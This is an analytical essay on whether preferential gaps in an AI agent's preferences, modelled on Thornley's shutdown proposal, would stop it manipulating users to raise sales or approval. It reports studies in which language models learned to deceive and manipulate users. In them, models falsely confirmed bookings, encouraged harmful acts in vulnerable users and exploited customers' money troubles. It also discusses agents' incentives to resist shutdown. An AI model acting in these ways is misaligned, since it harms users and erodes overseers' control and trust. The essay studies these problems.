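# Can gaps in an AI agent's preferences stop it manipulating people as a means to its goals?

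## Preferential gaps, and why an agent might be given them about people's preferences

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists even when one of them gets somewhat better or worse. Some AI alignment researchers propose building such gaps into artificial agents. The most developed proposal is for an agent that has no preference about how long it runs before people switch it off, in the hope that it will then have no reason to interfere with the switch. By extension, an agent with no preference about whether its users' preferences change would seem to have no reason to change them. The objection is that an agent with no preference about the change itself may still change what someone wants, because doing so brings about something the agent does have preferences about, such as sales or approval.

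### Indifference and gaps

*The Shutdown Problem*, a web post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, defines preference in terms of reliable choice. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference between them. The post sets aside other senses of the word, such as a feeling, a judgement that one thing is better than another, or an internal estimate of reward. This definition implies nothing about what the agent feels, if it feels anything, and an engineer can test for a preference by offering the agent the same choice many times.

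Agents usually choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, rather than between outcomes themselves. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery giving it probability 1, so one definition of preference covers both. In *The shutdown problem*, a journal article with nearly the same title as the post, Thornley (2024) takes the probabilities to be the agent's own beliefs. This matters for manipulation because an agent acts on what it expects persuasion to achieve, whether or not the persuasion would work.

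An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. One is indifference. Suppose someone offers you one of two identical envelopes, each with three dollar bills inside. You would take either, but you would take the left one if it had an extra bill and the right one if the left had a bill missing. Thornley calls these changes "sweetening" and "souring". A sweetening of X is any lottery the agent prefers to X, and a souring of X is any lottery the agent prefers X to. An agent is indifferent between X and Y when it lacks a preference between them and every sweetening or souring of either one produces a preference.

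Now suppose the choice is between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries you have no preference, and an extra dollar a year for either job wouldn't give you one. Your lack of preference is a preferential gap because it persists through at least some improvement or worsening of one option. You can't tell from a single choice whether an agent is indifferent or has a gap, because either kind of agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other. To find out, you have to improve one option and offer the choice again.

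A gap can also be local, meaning that a large enough improvement to one option closes it, or global, meaning that no improvement does. Most people's gap about clowning is local, because a high enough salary would settle their choice. The gaps Thornley wants in a shutdownable agent are global, so no amount of extra achievement in a long run of operation would make the agent prefer it to a short one.

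An agent without gaps has complete preferences, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that chooses by scoring every lottery on a single numerical scale has complete preferences. It is indifferent between two lotteries with equal scores, and any improvement to one raises its score above the other's. An agent with gaps therefore cannot choose by scoring every lottery on a single scale.

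### The trouble with having a stake

A designer might want an agent to have no preference about what people come to want, because otherwise the agent may have a reason to change their tastes. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for satisfying its user, as the user judges it on the day. The user loves theatre, and the agent can provide 4 units of satisfaction an evening to a person with that taste, but 9 to a person who loves television, which is cheap and always on (the numbers are invented). The agent then gains 5 units an evening by turning the theatre lover into a television lover, even though nobody gave it a preference against theatre. If it loses 20 units because the user grumbles during the change, it is ahead after the fifth evening.

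*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. In its simplified setting, a person has one of two sets of preferences, and a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then an agent that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change, in the sense that every optimal course of action alters how the person's preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. The paper's running example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy content scores −100 by his preferences at the time. Each later exposure scores +100 by his new preferences, so the gains outweigh the initial loss by the third step. Carroll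 and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Similar worries have been raised about language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalised systems, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences after long interaction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how alignment is measured. If alignment just means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's agency and one that shapes what they want can count as equally aligned.

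Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences is an obvious fix, but it can give the agent an incentive to preserve or restore those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot does best by encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, and later drifts back to his earlier views by chance, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again. An agent that directly preferred people's preferences to stay unchanged would be no better, because it would gain by keeping the theatre lover away from good television, and perhaps from friends who watch it.

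Scoring by initial preferences doesn't even reliably preserve them. In another case from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent serving his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet, which makes him wish he weren't one. They compare eight objectives and find fault with each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that in many cases the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

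People's preferences change as they learn things, grow older and argue with each other. The designer would like an agent that neither speeds up these changes nor holds them back, which is why an agent with no stake in them is appealing.

But the designer would not want to treat every change an agent causes as manipulation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They take their test from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an influence is manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They add that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone might be glad to have grown fond of opera by going to it, but appalled to learn that a subliminal technique had produced the same fondness. On this approach, manipulation is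 changing a person's preferences, beliefs or choices by illegitimate influence. It is instrumental when the agent does it because the change helps it obtain something it ranks.

It is hard to say where legitimate influence ends, and we may not be able to settle the question mathematically. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can be made to look desirable by keeping the structure of Bob's case and changing the story. Gaps are attractive here because the designer needs to specify only which outcomes differ in the person's preferences, without defining manipulation.

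### Why a gap and not indifference

The simplest way to give an agent no stake in a change would be to make it indifferent to the change, but a useful agent also has to prefer some things to others. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, then any improvement to one of them, however slight, makes it prefer that one. *The Shutdown Problem* gives a short proof of this for shutdown times. The version below replaces shutdown times with changes in a person's preferences, a substitution that is not Thornley's.

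Take a sales agent that prefers two sales to one, and consider three outcomes:

- the user's preferences stay as they were and the agent makes one sale;
- the user's preferences stay as they were and the agent makes two sales;
- the user's preferences change and the agent makes some fixed number of sales.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between the outcome with the change and one sale without it. Two sales are a sweetening of one, and any sweetening turns indifference into a preference, so the agent must prefer two sales without the change to the outcome with it. If the agent is instead indifferent between the outcome with the change and two sales without it, it must prefer the change to one sale without it, because one sale is a souring of two. Either way, it has a preference between an outcome where the user's preferences changed and one where they did not. With a hundred possible sales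 totals instead of two, a complete agent could lack a preference between the changed outcome and at most one of them.

The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* reaches the same conclusion from what an agent would spend resources on. Its agent prefers outcome A2 to outcome A1, but will not spend resources to swap either one for a third outcome, B, or to swap B for either one. If it were indifferent between B and each of the other two, it would also be indifferent between A1 and A2, which it is not. So its preferences must contain a gap.

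A designer could try to tune an agent's rewards so that it was exactly indifferent between outcomes where the user's preferences change and outcomes where they don't, but one unforeseen extra sale would create a preference. A preferential gap seems more robust because it doesn't depend on an exact balance. The agent can prefer two sales to one within each group of outcomes and still lack a preference across the groups. The gap should be global, meaning that it holds however many extra sales are at stake. If it held for three extra sales but not for thirty, an agent that could gain thirty by changing its user's mind would prefer to do so.

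If an agent could be made to care about people, gaps might seem unnecessary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar point about shutdown: an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a shutdown request and trying to evade it. That seems right, but Thornley seeks another approach because such care may be hard to instil and hard to verify. Even an agent with a trained aversion to tampering with its off switch might have learned to avoid only the methods of tampering that came up in training. The same worry applies at least as strongly to manipulation, which takes more forms than tampering with a switch.

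Thornley's proposal came out of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives the current version. In it, the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a whole possible course of the agent's operation, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent always has a gap between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley remarks in a footnote that similar conditions may have other uses.

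*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such use. It describes an assistant whose reward depends on its current context, such as the instruction its user has given it. If the assistant adds up reward across contexts, it has an incentive to get into high-reward contexts and stay there, for example by persuading or manipulating the user into giving instructions that are easier to satisfy. Shutdown is a special case, a switch to a context that never gives any reward. The proposed remedy follows Thornley's. The assistant has complete preferences among trajectories that share a schedule, meaning the same contexts taking effect at the same times, but has preferential gaps between trajectories with different schedules. It would still work hard at whatever task it had, but would not reliably favour one schedule over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues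 concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

But an instruction differs from a preference, since a user can keep giving the same instruction while coming to want something quite different. Placing the gaps between outcomes that differ in what people prefer goes beyond both the shutdown proposal and the one about contexts.

### A sales agent

Suppose an agent sells a product to one user, and sales are its ranked good, meaning the thing it has preferences about. The user ends up with either their original preferences (O) or changed ones (C). O and C are each the class of all outcomes in which the user has those preferences. In C, the user wants the product much more than before and so buys more of it.

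The agent can Inform or Persuade. If it Informs, it describes the product accurately and answers questions. There is then a 0.1 chance that the user's preferences change, as they sometimes do when people learn about something. If it Persuades, it influences the user by means that bypass reflection. This raises the chance of C to 0.9, but the effort means the agent makes one fewer sale, whether or not the user's preferences change.

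| Action | Chance of O | Sales in O | Chance of C | Sales in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Persuade | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The sales case takes its structure from Thornley's example of an agent that makes paperclips and can allow or resist its own shutdown. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but raises the chance of a longer run from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarly, Persuade does worse than Inform within each class, and its only advantage is making C more likely. An agent that simply maximised expected sales would choose Persuade because most of the sales are in C.

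## How the agent comes to manipulate as a means

A builder may have no feelings about an oak and still cut it down, because the house is going to stand where it grows. The sales agent could treat its user's preferences the same way. It has no preference about whether they change, but a user in C buys more. Written out in premises, the objection is:

1. The agent has no preference about preference change as such.
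2. The agent prefers more sales to fewer.
3. Changing the user's preferences would raise sales.
4. If an act would raise something the agent prefers to have more of, the agent has a reason to do it, and will do it unless something else it ranks counts against it.
5. So the agent has a reason to change the user's preferences.

The lack of preference in premise 1 gives the user no protection here, although the designer hoped it would. It even removes some, because an agent that disliked changing people would weigh that dislike against the extra sales, whereas this agent weighs only the cost of the persuasion.

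Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the nearest published case, an assistant that talks its user into giving easier instructions. A web post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, makes the related point that we should expect an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences to change the humans if it can. The sales agent's goal doesn't mention preferences, so its designer may be slower to see the problem.

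Premise 3 depends on the market and on the agent's abilities, and it will be false for some products and some users. Premise 2 looks harder to give up, since a sales agent that doesn't prefer more sales is useless. But Premise 2 could mean that the agent prefers more sales whatever the user ends up wanting, or only when comparing outcomes in which the user wants the same things. The argument requires the first, broader reading. A designer can try to make that reading false by placing gaps between O and C, and then the width of the gaps matters a great deal.

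Without any gaps, expected sales settle the choice:

- Inform: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8
- Persuade: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

Persuade is ahead by 5.4 sales. It raises the chance of C by 0.8, and a user in C buys 8 more than a user in O, so the shift adds 6.4 sales. The effort of persuading subtracts 1.

### Lacks of preference that give way

An agent that maximises expected sales already satisfies premise 1. It has no preference between five sales in O and five sales in C, because it ranks outcomes only by sales. So a designer who asks for "no preference about preference change as such" may get an ordinary sales maximiser.

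Suppose the designer trains for this lack of preference directly, by rewarding the agent for choosing at random whenever two outcomes have equal sales. The agent passes every such test. But it always chooses six sales in C over five in O, so by the test in *The Shutdown Problem* it is only indifferent between outcomes with equal sales. An evaluator who offered only pairs with equal sales would not discover this. And since the agent will cross from O to C for one extra sale, it will also cross for eight.

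A real gap has to survive some extra sales. One way to model such a gap is to give the agent a set of utility functions instead of one. Each function counts sales, and adds a fixed number c if the user's preferences end up in C:

- utility in O = sales
- utility in C = sales + c

The set contains one utility function for each value of c from −k to k. The functions range from one that counts a change in the user as a loss of k sales to one that counts the same change as a gain of k sales. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function gives it the higher expected utility. This model is an illustration and isn't part of Thornley's proposal, but similar devices are familiar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities that take a range of values among the ways to represent incomplete preferences, and the web post *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as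 a system of subagents.

The number k is the width of the gap, measured in sales. With k = 5, the agent has no preference between four sales in C and two in O, and it still has none if the four become five or six. At eight sales in C the difference is 6, which is more than k, so even the most hostile member votes for C.

In the choice between Inform and Persuade, the function that assigns value c to C puts Persuade ahead by 5.4 + 0.8c. Persuading raises the probability of C by 0.8, so differences in the value the functions assign to C are multiplied by 0.8. The result depends on the function that assigns C the lowest value, c = −k.

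| Width of gap (k) | Persuade's advantage for the most hostile member | Persuade's advantage for the keenest member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | Persuade |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9.4 | Persuade |
| 6.75 | 0 | 10.8 | No preference |
| 8 | −1.0 | 11.8 | No preference |

At k = 5, the agent has a preferential gap about its user's preferences but still manipulates the user every time. A tester who added a sale or two to one side would have confirmed the gap and might have concluded that the user was safe from manipulation.

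At k = 8 the incentive no longer produces a preference, but the agent would still sometimes choose Persuade. To make the agent reliably choose Inform, the designer needs a further condition on how it treats costs.

Even this result fails if changing the user gains enough extra sales. Suppose a changed user buys two more than before, so that the sales in C are 12 under Inform and 11 under Persuade. Expected sales are then 3.0 and 10.0. The member of the k = 8 committee most opposed to Persuade subtracts 6.4 from its advantage of 7.0, which leaves 0.6, so the committee again unanimously prefers Persuade. More generally, if a user in C buys s more than a user in O, and persuading still loses one sale, the agent prefers Persuade whenever s is greater than k + 1.25. So for any finite width the designer picks, a large enough s makes the agent prefer Persuade.

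Stakes like these can grow without anyone noticing. If the agent runs a single campaign that changes either all of ten such users or none, and the gap of width 8 covers the whole group, every sales figure is ten times larger. Persuade's advantage is then 54 sales, and the most hostile member can subtract only 6.4. The designer could allow a width of 8 for each user, or 80 for the group, which restores the lack of preference. But that adjusts only for the number of users. If each user keeps buying for years, the gains outgrow the gap again.

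The gap also fails in the other direction. If a user in O buys more than a user in C, a large enough difference gives the agent a reason to stop the user's preferences from changing, perhaps by hiding a better product. If a designer could put an upper limit on any gain the agent might make from changing or preserving someone's preferences, they could set k above that limit. But such a limit is hard to trust when the agent finds new ways to sell. The natural alternative is a global gap, which no number of sales can close.

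### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

The arithmetic above uses invented numbers, but whether the agent could have this kind of incentive at all depends on what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check this with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility, and others for variables such as the user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

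They define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X by a thought experiment. Let the agent make its best decision, and let everything follow as it normally would, except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If expected utility would then be different, the agent's influence on X matters to how well it does:

expected utility with X as it would be under d ≠ expected utility

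The comparison uses what the agent knows when it decides. If several policies are equally good, the inequality must hold for all of them.

The agent that maximises expected sales does best by choosing Persuade, which yields 8.2 expected sales. If persuading took the same effort and lost the same sale, but the user's preferences turned out as they would have under Inform, expected sales would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The difference of 6.4 is the value to the agent of the shift from O to C, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences.

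Everitt and colleagues also prove a theorem for telling from the diagram alone whether the incentive is possible. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the utility. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers creates the incentive, though others may not. Their example is a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so there is such a path. They suggest that the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

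The system has no instrumental control incentive on the opinions the user held at the start, however, because its actions cannot affect them. This is true even though it would benefit if it could set them.

In the sales agent's diagram, one arrow runs directly from the action to sales, because persuading takes effort. Another runs from the action to the user's preferences, which affect sales, and sales determine utility. Premise 1 of the objection rules out only a direct arrow from the user's preferences to the agent's utility. It doesn't rule out the path through sales, and a local gap doesn't remove that path either. The framework assumes an agent with a single utility function, but one can apply it to each member of the committee in turn. With k = 5, the effect through the user's preferences amounts to between 2.4 and 10.4 sales, so every member has an incentive to change those preferences.

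Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and that you have to know the causal relationships before you can draw it. The first limit is serious here because k = 5 and k = 8 differ only in the strength of the incentive. The test also doesn't detect side effects. If the agent's sales talk spoiled the user's taste for music without affecting sales, the agent would have no instrumental control incentive on that taste, however often the damage occurred. That is the right result for a question about manipulation as a means. Some other proposals try to remove the causal path itself by scoring the agent as though its actions couldn't affect what the user wants.

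### Language models trained on approval

The objection assumes that ranking a good such as sales or approval can be enough to produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to please simulated users.

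A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process on new conversations with the updated model. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, booking tickets, advice about risky actions and political questions, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts.

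Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users to steal or take drugs when they wanted that encouragement. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. In the conversations about risky actions, the simulated users were unsure what to do, and those who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This case is the closest match to the sales agent, because the reply changes the user's choice, which then raises the rating.

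The most telling results concern which users the model targeted. The researchers made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval, and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. If training had simply made the model prone to giving bad advice, it would presumably have given bad advice to everyone. In one version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red.

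The researchers had a separate model screen out problematic conversations before each round of training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model being trained from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began nudging users not to book instead. Like the false claims, this avoided the bad ratings that follow when a user hears about an error.

All this fits the idea that the model manipulated users as a means to approval, but it is less clear that approval was its goal. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. Perhaps it had learned a set of habits, each tied to the kind of user with whom that habit had earned approval. Defining preference as reliable choice doesn't distinguish such habits from a goal, and an exploited user would have little reason to care about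 the difference.

The experiment has other limits. The users were simulated, and some of the situations were contrived, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool, for instance, always failed. They call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what people value. So the model learned illegitimate influence, but the experiment doesn't show that it would learn to move someone from O to C permanently. And nobody had engineered preferential gaps into this model or the models in the later experiments below. Such experiments support the premise that a ranked good can be enough, but they don't show how an agent with gaps would behave.

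Commercial developers often train on the scores of a preference model, which predicts what people will like, instead of on raw approval. This may help somewhat. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a preference model meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured replies that could disempower the user, but had no strong preference for them. It warns that ordinary training of this kind may not be enough to reduce the problem if the model's data mostly capture how satisfied people are in the moment.

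The evidence is more mixed when sales are the ranked good. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would choose. With one training method, Llama's pitches won about 56% of head-to-head contests against the untrained model's, and the share containing misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also chose the trained model's pitches 56% of the time. The other model, Qwen, went from misrepresenting products in 0.91% of its pitches to as much as 1.43%, but its pitches sold hardly any better. If misrepresentation caused the extra sales, we would expect Qwen's sales to have improved more than Llama's.

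Stronger effects appear when the agent is rewarded for changing the listener's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials and rewarded them for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Because the reward was for changing a belief, this isn't manipulation as a means to some further goal, and the model failed to recognise some of the fabrications as false. The study still shows why rewarding results is risky. Logical argument also moved the juror, but the reward depended only on how far the juror moved, not on whether the model used argument or fabrication.

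A model may need no extra training to behave this way. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option they wouldn't otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer was eligible for a $420 refund and mentioned that money was extremely tight. The assistant gave this as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead. Fourteen of the models pushed the option they were told to, and twelve used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. To check that the models were responding to the weakness itself, the researchers compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Across the nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not.

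GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. It barely pursued the goal, so we can't tell whether it would have done so honestly.

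## A gap between all outcomes that differ in the person's preferences

A gap eight sales wide stopped the sales agent from preferring Persuade, but the preference returned when a changed user bought slightly more. Thornley's design for shutdown avoids this problem by using global gaps between all trajectories that differ in length. The equivalent design for people's preferences would give the agent preferences only between outcomes in the same class. The sales agent would prefer ten sales to nine if the user ends up in C, and two to one if the user ends up in O. It would have no preference between any number of sales in O and any number in C.

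This makes the objection's second premise false on its broader reading. It doesn't yet show that the agent will leave the user alone, because the agent has to choose between acts with uncertain results. Thornley has a proof that deals with this uncertainty in the case of shutdown. The extension to human preferences given here is derived from that proof but isn't Thornley's.

### The proof for shutdown

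Thornley calls the starting condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length hardly matter, and the proof applies even to an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

The gaps first have to extend from trajectories to lotteries. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. An act that makes early shutdown 99% likely and one that makes it 1% likely are same-length lotteries, as long as both leave open the same later times. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. Designers could train for this directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and some conditions that a competent agent should meet anyway. The most important is Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible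 outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. When X and Y have no lengths in common, POST rules out a preference between any outcome of X and any outcome of Y, so the agent can't prefer either lottery.

Under the next condition, which Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, an agent with no preference between some lotteries prefers not to pay to make one of them more likely. More precisely, suppose lottery X consists of parts X₁ to Xₙ, and the agent lacks a preference between any two of them. Lottery Y consists of parts Y₁ to Yₙ, perhaps with very different probabilities. Every part of each lottery is possible, but none is certain. If the agent finds each part of X at least as good as the matching part of Y, and prefers at least one part of X to its match, then it prefers X to Y.

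This leads almost directly to Neutrality, which says that the agent never accepts a worse result given one length, without a better result given another, merely to shift probability between lengths. We can divide each lottery by length, so that X₁ is what X yields given the earliest possible shutdown, X₂ is what it yields given the next earliest, and so on. The agent lacks a preference between these parts because their lengths differ. So if X does at least as well as Y given every length, and better given one, the costly-shift condition implies that the agent prefers X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

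Maximality extends this to choices among several options. Under it, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the options that remain. Finally, Thornley assumes that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that does at least as well given every length and better given at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. When it is true, the agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown to each way of resisting, so it doesn't resist.

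### The same steps for a person's preferences

Negative Dominance, the costly-shift condition and Maximality don't mention shutdown, so they carry over unchanged. The other steps need translating.

| For shutdown | For a person's preferences |
|---|---|
| Preferences only between trajectories of the same length | Preferences only between outcomes in the same class |
| Preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to the same lengths | Preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to the same classes |
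| The agent never pays merely to shift probability between lengths | The agent never pays merely to shift probability between classes |
| Every way of resisting does worse than some way of allowing shutdown | Every way of manipulating does worse than some way of not manipulating |

In the last row, "does worse" means no better in any class and worse in at least one.

The sales agent's choice fits this pattern. Both acts leave some chance of O and some chance of C, and Inform leads to one more sale in each class (2 rather than 1 in O, and 10 rather than 9 in C), so a neutral agent reliably informs. It would still inform if the figures in C were 1,000 and 999.

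The agent might also have a third option, Demonstrate, a long and accurate demonstration that makes one sale in O and fourteen in C. Neutrality doesn't rank Inform against Demonstrate, because each does better in one class. But the agent prefers Inform to Persuade, so by Maximality it never chooses Persuade from the three.

Neutrality also stops the agent from giving up sales to keep people as they are. Suppose it could lower the chance of C from 0.1 to 0.01 by keeping the user away from certain information, but would make one fewer sale in either class. That option does worse than Inform in both classes, so the agent doesn't choose it, which is what the designer wanted.

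The reasoning may look like a well-known mistake. Thornley discusses a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. Refusing would still be a mistake, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that it is a mistake only because you prefer an intact windshield without the $10 to a smashed one with it. The neutral sales agent has no equivalent preference for nine sales in C over two in O. An agent with a gap five sales wide does have that preference, since the difference is seven. It would make the same mistake if it ignored the probabilities, so neutrality suits only an agent whose gaps are global.

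### What the gap does without the costly-shift condition

This result depends largely on the costly-shift condition, not only on the global gap. In the committee of utility functions, for example, removing the limit k lets c, the value a member puts on the user ending up in C, be any number, which makes the gap global. Persuade's advantage is still 5.4 + 0.8c, which is 5.4 for the member with c = 0 and −2.6 for the member with c = −10. Because the members disagree about which act is better, the agent has no preference between the two and sometimes chooses Persuade. The global gap is therefore no more effective here than a gap of eight sales.

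This doesn't depend on a peculiar choice of committee. Under the Independence axiom, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a gamble between X and a third lottery Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Every committee that follows the unanimity rule satisfies this axiom. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove a converse in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. When the possible outcomes form a compact space, as any finite list of outcomes does, incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility can be represented by a set of utility functions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) states the same unanimity rule for "at least as good as".

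Suppose an agent satisfies these axioms, ranks lotteries within each class by expected sales, and has a gap between no sales in C and a hundred sales in O. At least one of its utility functions must score no sales in C above a hundred sales in O, because otherwise the agent would find the hundred sales at least as good and there would be no gap. That function also scores Persuade above Inform, since persuading makes C so much more likely. So the agent can't reliably prefer Inform. A global gap combined with Independence permits the agent to inform, but doesn't make it refuse to manipulate.

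An agent can lack a preference between outcomes and still have one between lotteries over those outcomes. Suppose a user might keep their original preferences (O), change mildly (M) or change drastically (D). Each member of a committee scores O as sales + t, M as sales + 1 and D as sales − t, and there is a member for every number t. The agent then has a global gap between any two of the three classes. Now suppose it can either make M certain or flip a coin between O and D, with the same sales in every case. The t and −t cancel in the coin flip, so every member scores M higher by 1. The agent therefore reliably steers the user into a mild change, though it has no preference between M and O or between M and D.

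Negative Dominance rules this out, so it can't hold for every agent that satisfies Independence. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that the two principles conflict whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, and develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and rejects Independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) considers giving up Negative Dominance instead, and points out that in some infinite cases it conflicts with another attractive principle even when preferences are complete. The choice is easier for a designer who wants Neutrality, because Neutrality is incompatible with Independence anyway.

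A variation on one of Thornley's cases shows the incompatibility. Suppose persuading loses a sale only in C, so that both acts make two sales in O. The neutral agent still prefers Inform, which makes ten sales in C, while persuading makes nine. Now suppose the agent must commit to one act before a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent carries out the act. If it lands tails, the user changes anyway and buys nothing.

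| Option | Average sales in O | Average sales in C |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 2 | 10 |
| Persuade | 2 | 9 |
| Inform if heads | 2 | 0.91 |
| Persuade if heads | 2 | 4.26 |

Persuading increases the share of profitable cases in C, which raises the average. The neutral agent therefore prefers "Persuade if heads" to "Inform if heads", even though it prefers Inform to Persuade. An agent that can bind itself in advance might exploit this.

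### The case for refusing costly shifts

So without the costly-shift condition, the agent is permitted to refuse but not required to, and accepting the condition means giving up Independence. Thornley defends the condition with an example of an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get. If you have no preference between any of the flavours and the server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, surely you would keep the dollar. Thornley thinks you would do so whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have gaps between them.

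If you are indifferent between two outcomes, it is hard to deny that paying a dollar to shift the odds between them is foolish, because the dollar buys you nothing. This is less clear if you have a preferential gap between them. Suppose a lottery will assign you one of two careers and you are torn between them. Paying a little to improve the odds of one doesn't seem foolish if part of you badly wants it. Someone with a gap may have strong reasons on both sides, unlike someone who is indifferent, who has no reason on either. In the committee model, some members think the payment is worth making, and the standard axioms allow you to make it.

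Thornley also imagines that on Mondays you can pick a flavour or spin the wheel, while on Tuesdays you must spin but can bribe the server. You break the condition if you are willing to spin on Monday and to bribe on Tuesday. This looks odd, because you have no reason to bribe the server unless you prefer one flavour, and if you do, you could just pick it on Monday. But a torn person might do both, with a different consideration deciding their choice each day.

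Thornley's remaining argument is about training. An agent that fetches coffee can take either of two identical cups at random, and nobody needs to correct it. If it bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often, it would waste the user's money, so training would discourage the bribe. Thornley generalises that when a trained agent chooses at random, the user probably doesn't mind which result they get, and so wouldn't want the agent to spend resources on getting a particular one.

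That generalisation is weaker for manipulation. People often care a great deal about what they come to want, and the agent would choose at random between classes only because its designer had trained it to. The seller may also gain from the change. If it rewards the agent for total sales, Persuade earns more on average, so ordinary training would encourage the agent to pay for the shift in the cases that matter.

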